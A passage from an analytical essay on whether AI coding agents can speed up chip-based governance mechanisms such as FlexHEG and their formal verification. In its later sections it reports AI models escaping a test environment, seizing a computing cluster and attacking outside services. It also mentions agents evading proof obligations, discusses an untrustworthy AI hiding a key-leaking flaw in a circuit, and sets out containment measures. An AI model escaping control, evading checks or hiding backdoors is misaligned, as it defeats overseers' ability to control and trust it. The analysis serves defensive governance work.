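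Even these figures overstate how much AI could help. The design phase includes manufacturing, which a better coding agent can't speed up much, and Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change to a chip's architecture takes Nvidia three years from design to rollout. Replacement would also take longer if chip production stopped growing so quickly. And chips too old for leading AI development can still do a lot of other work that a treaty might cover.

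The CNAS study gives similar figures. According to Ansari, it estimates that chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development and another four years for sufficiently widespread deployment. Instant development would therefore make the whole process 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Onni Aarne is an author of both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

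A project that began in January 2027 and followed the 3.7-to-7.9-year estimate would finish between the autumn of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, so that it could go into the enormous data centres planned for the second half of the decade. Ansari adds that governance through hardware is practical while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may last no longer than it takes to develop and deploy the mechanisms.

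### Updating existing chips

Firmware updates and retrofitted devices can be deployed without waiting for old chips to become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne think either could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate with current hardware. They would prefer to put a retrofitted guarantee processor in the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster. Outside developers could modify this component more easily than the AI chip itself.

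Engineering takes up a larger share of the time on these routes, so AI helps more. Suppose the project takes three years, with two and a half years for engineering and six months for installation. Making engineering five times faster would cut the total to one year, and instant engineering would cut it to six months. Stronger AI might therefore matter in an emergency, for example if governments signed a treaty and wanted to start enforcing it that year.

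AI can't supply the manufacturer's signature that secure boot requires. But an AI server contains components from several companies, so a project might succeed with a network-controller maker's help even if the AI chip's designer refused. Petrie and Aarne consider integration with modern hardware the main uncertainty, and recommend studying how often AI chips need maintenance and exactly when their memory changes.

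New firmware also can't add physical defences that the chip lacks, such as a glitch detector. The fastest routes therefore work best against covert adversaries who allow inspections. A government that wants protection from an open adversary may have to wait for new chips.

### More code, but not many more products

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that much of the gain from AI coding is lost before release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

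A governance mechanism involves even more work besides coding. Someone has to obtain the hardware, fit devices into racks, persuade data-centre operators to accept them and pay attackers to try to break them. IFP calls access to hardware a major bottleneck. A leading AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. If a team can't get a server to test on, a better coding assistant will only give it more ideas it can't test. Shared test clusters might speed up the work more than a stronger model would.

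### What today's tools can already do

The case for starting with today's assistants is strongest for circuits and firmware, where AI systems have already found helper assertions for hardware proofs and proved Signal's security guarantees.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, expects coding agents to make formal verification practical for infrastructure where it used to be too expensive. It argues that securing only the parts that people can define formally would still greatly reduce an attacker's options. This fits a governance chip well because the permanent start-up code and the licence check are small and have clear jobs.

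The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study, divides the programme into two parts. One makes long-term bets on new theory and infrastructure for AI-assisted formal methods, and the other pays teams to apply current capabilities to important practical problems. ARIA hopes that AI will eventually provide stronger guarantees, over larger systems, than people could achieve alone, but the second part can proceed before then.

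Galois' *High Voltage* describes a planned experiment close in scale to the licensing firmware. Galois and Math, Inc. plan to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of deployed Linux kernel code that carry out the opening handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. They want to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe, and to do so faster than manual verification would. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology is funding the test.

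*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 post, calls verifying code that interacts with devices a distant prospect and recommends concentrating on functions that only turn inputs into outputs. The proofs about Signal and xv6 make this assessment look too pessimistic, although an AI chip's many devices remain a harder case.

### What a machine can and can't check

For some security tasks, people don't have to trust the AI agent, because they can check the result without knowing how or why the agent produced it.

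| What the agent produces | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A proof | Run independent proof checkers |
| A report of a bug | Reproduce the failure in a test |
| A repair to a circuit | Prove that it meets the specification, then test it |
| A masked circuit | Run a leakage checker, then measure the manufactured chip |
| A specification | People must decide whether it says what they want; tests can expose some errors |
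| A list of possible attacks | People can look for omissions, but nothing can show that the list is complete |
| A claim that no bugs remain | Search again with different methods, or prove the code correct |
| A design for an enclosure | Build prototypes and pay people to break into them |

The first three rows cover much of the work on circuits and firmware, but the later rows matter just as much to a determined attacker. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* divides verification into six stages, starting with identifying what needs protection, modelling threats and planning tests. An agent can produce a convincing document for each of these early stages, but no program can confirm that the document is complete.

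Much can depend on the missing item, as in the case of a rule against training runs above 10^26 operations. Petrie and Aarne propose a log with a separate entry for each chip that contributed to a result. Chips attach the log to the data they send. The receiving device compares that log with its own, keeps the higher figure for each chip, and then adds the entries.

The log's separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If A kept only a running total, it would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000.

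An AI agent could write this counter and prove that it adds correctly, but the proof wouldn't reveal a simple way around the rule. An owner could stop a training run just below the limit, save the half-trained model and load it into a new run as ordinary data, which would reset the count to zero. Petrie and Aarne foresaw this, and suggest that auditors check where incoming data came from or that the device delay the data for a long time. They calculate that with a three-month delay, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations.

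*Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the general problem as three gaps. The property people care about may differ from the specification, the specification may differ from the implementation, and the implementation may differ from physical reality. Today's provers are very good at closing the middle gap. The restart trick falls in the first gap, and using a laser to flip a bit in the allowance register falls in the last.

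Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check important AI plans is therefore too broad for proofs but still useful for physical designs. If an untrustworthy AI designed a circuit that satisfied every assertion but revealed its key through an electrical effect no engineer had thought to model, the engineers would be in the same position as the person looking at the air conditioner. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a debate about how well Yudkowsky's list has aged, doubts his claim but defends a narrower version, that people might understand an unfamiliar design in principle but need months or years they don't have.

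Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the AI for ordinary designs. An agent that proves an existing, well-studied processor correct has far fewer places to hide something than one that designs a new processor. Simple signature schemes and standard cells with distinct images are preferable for the same reason, even where an AI could find something smaller or faster.

### Whether "weak" describes these tools

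It is hard to call today's strongest assistants weak. They are general-purpose agents that can work for days, and the skills needed to find a flaw in boot firmware are also useful for breaking into servers. Yudkowsky makes this point in *AGI Ruin* by arguing that no AI could learn to drive red cars without also being able to drive blue ones.

Recent incidents support this concern. In July, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported a smaller incident, in which a model it was testing acted harmfully outside the test.

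Some useful tools, such as AutoReal, the small model tested on seL4's theorems, are too weak to be expected to take over a computing cluster. But the largest results, such as the proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries, came from teams of much more capable agents. Engineers will want those agents for most of the hardening work, so they will need safeguards other than the model's weakness.

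An agent can do damage while it works, so checking its output isn't enough. It may have access to an unreleased chip design, a list of unfixed bugs or the keys used to sign firmware. It could copy any of these, or change a file that nobody planned to check. A careful manufacturer would run the agent without an internet connection, keep the signing keys on machines the agent can't reach, and use separate computers to check everything it produces. Agents have already evaded proof obligations in ordinary projects, so the people who approve the specification should keep their own copy of it.

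Some readers of Yudkowsky's list have suggested that there should be a range of AI systems capable enough to do valuable research but not to deceive their overseers and escape. Today's assistants seem to be in that range when companies contain them properly. However, according to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, the hard part may be stopping at AI that can do research on its own, before it becomes much more capable than people.

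That problem is serious for a plan that takes four to eight years. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. It also cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. New chips would displace old ones only between 2030 and 2034. Governments might therefore need to slow AI development before the hardware for verifying a slowdown is ready. In that case, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the monitoring, using satellite images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

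These forecasts are uncertain, and IFP notes that faster research may only keep progress on its current trend. But even if progress is more modest than forecast, stronger AI will probably arrive during the project, whether or not the project needs it.

### Where stronger AI might be needed

Protecting hardware against an adversary who attacks openly is the task most likely to be beyond today's tools. Petrie and Aarne planned their enclosure project around existing methods of tamper evidence because they wanted results within one to three years. They would leave an enclosure that can withstand a state's open attack to a separate project, and they suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security are better placed to judge whether it is feasible. A much stronger AI might invent better sensors or materials.

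This work may be limited more by slow, expensive testing than by a lack of intelligence. AI has improved quickly at proofs partly because a computer can score millions of attempts at almost no cost. Each attempt to drill into a sealed server takes days and may destroy expensive equipment. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could tolerate a million failed attempts at much larger tasks. An AI that could predict the result of an attack without trying it would be extremely useful, but a regulator would still want a physical test showing that the attack fails.

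IFP proposes a competition to produce such evidence. Each team would receive a small AI cluster and run real workloads on it under mock agreements with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved another team had cheated. Today's assistants could help every team prepare, and the results would show which mechanisms survived attacks by people with a strong incentive to defeat them.

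Attackers will have AI assistants too. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that offence is structurally easier than defence, and that many industries are slow to protect themselves because of regulation, old equipment or the cost of interruptions. A chipmaker has the advantage of checking its design with the best available model before anyone else sees it. But IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are only about eight months behind the leading American ones. If a chip takes eight months to get from tape-out to its first customer, attackers could have a model as good as the one used to check it by the day it arrives. If the chip then stays in service for five years, attackers will have much better models by the end of that time.

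If a manufacturer uses today's AI to search for bugs and finds none in 2027, that gives little assurance against the models of 2032, which may find bugs that no current model can recognise. A proof doesn't weaken in the same way. If the firmware rejects every used licence on the processor that the proof describes, a more intelligent attacker can't find a licence file that makes it accept one. The attacker would have to look for a mistake in the specification or attack the physical chip.

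Engineers can use later models to reexamine specifications and improve a chip's updatable firmware, provided the owner installs the updates. They can't change the circuits or the read-only start-up code after the chip is made. If a chip goes to the factory in 2028, its designers can check those parts only with the AI available by then, but someone attacking it in 2034 can use models developed in the six years since.
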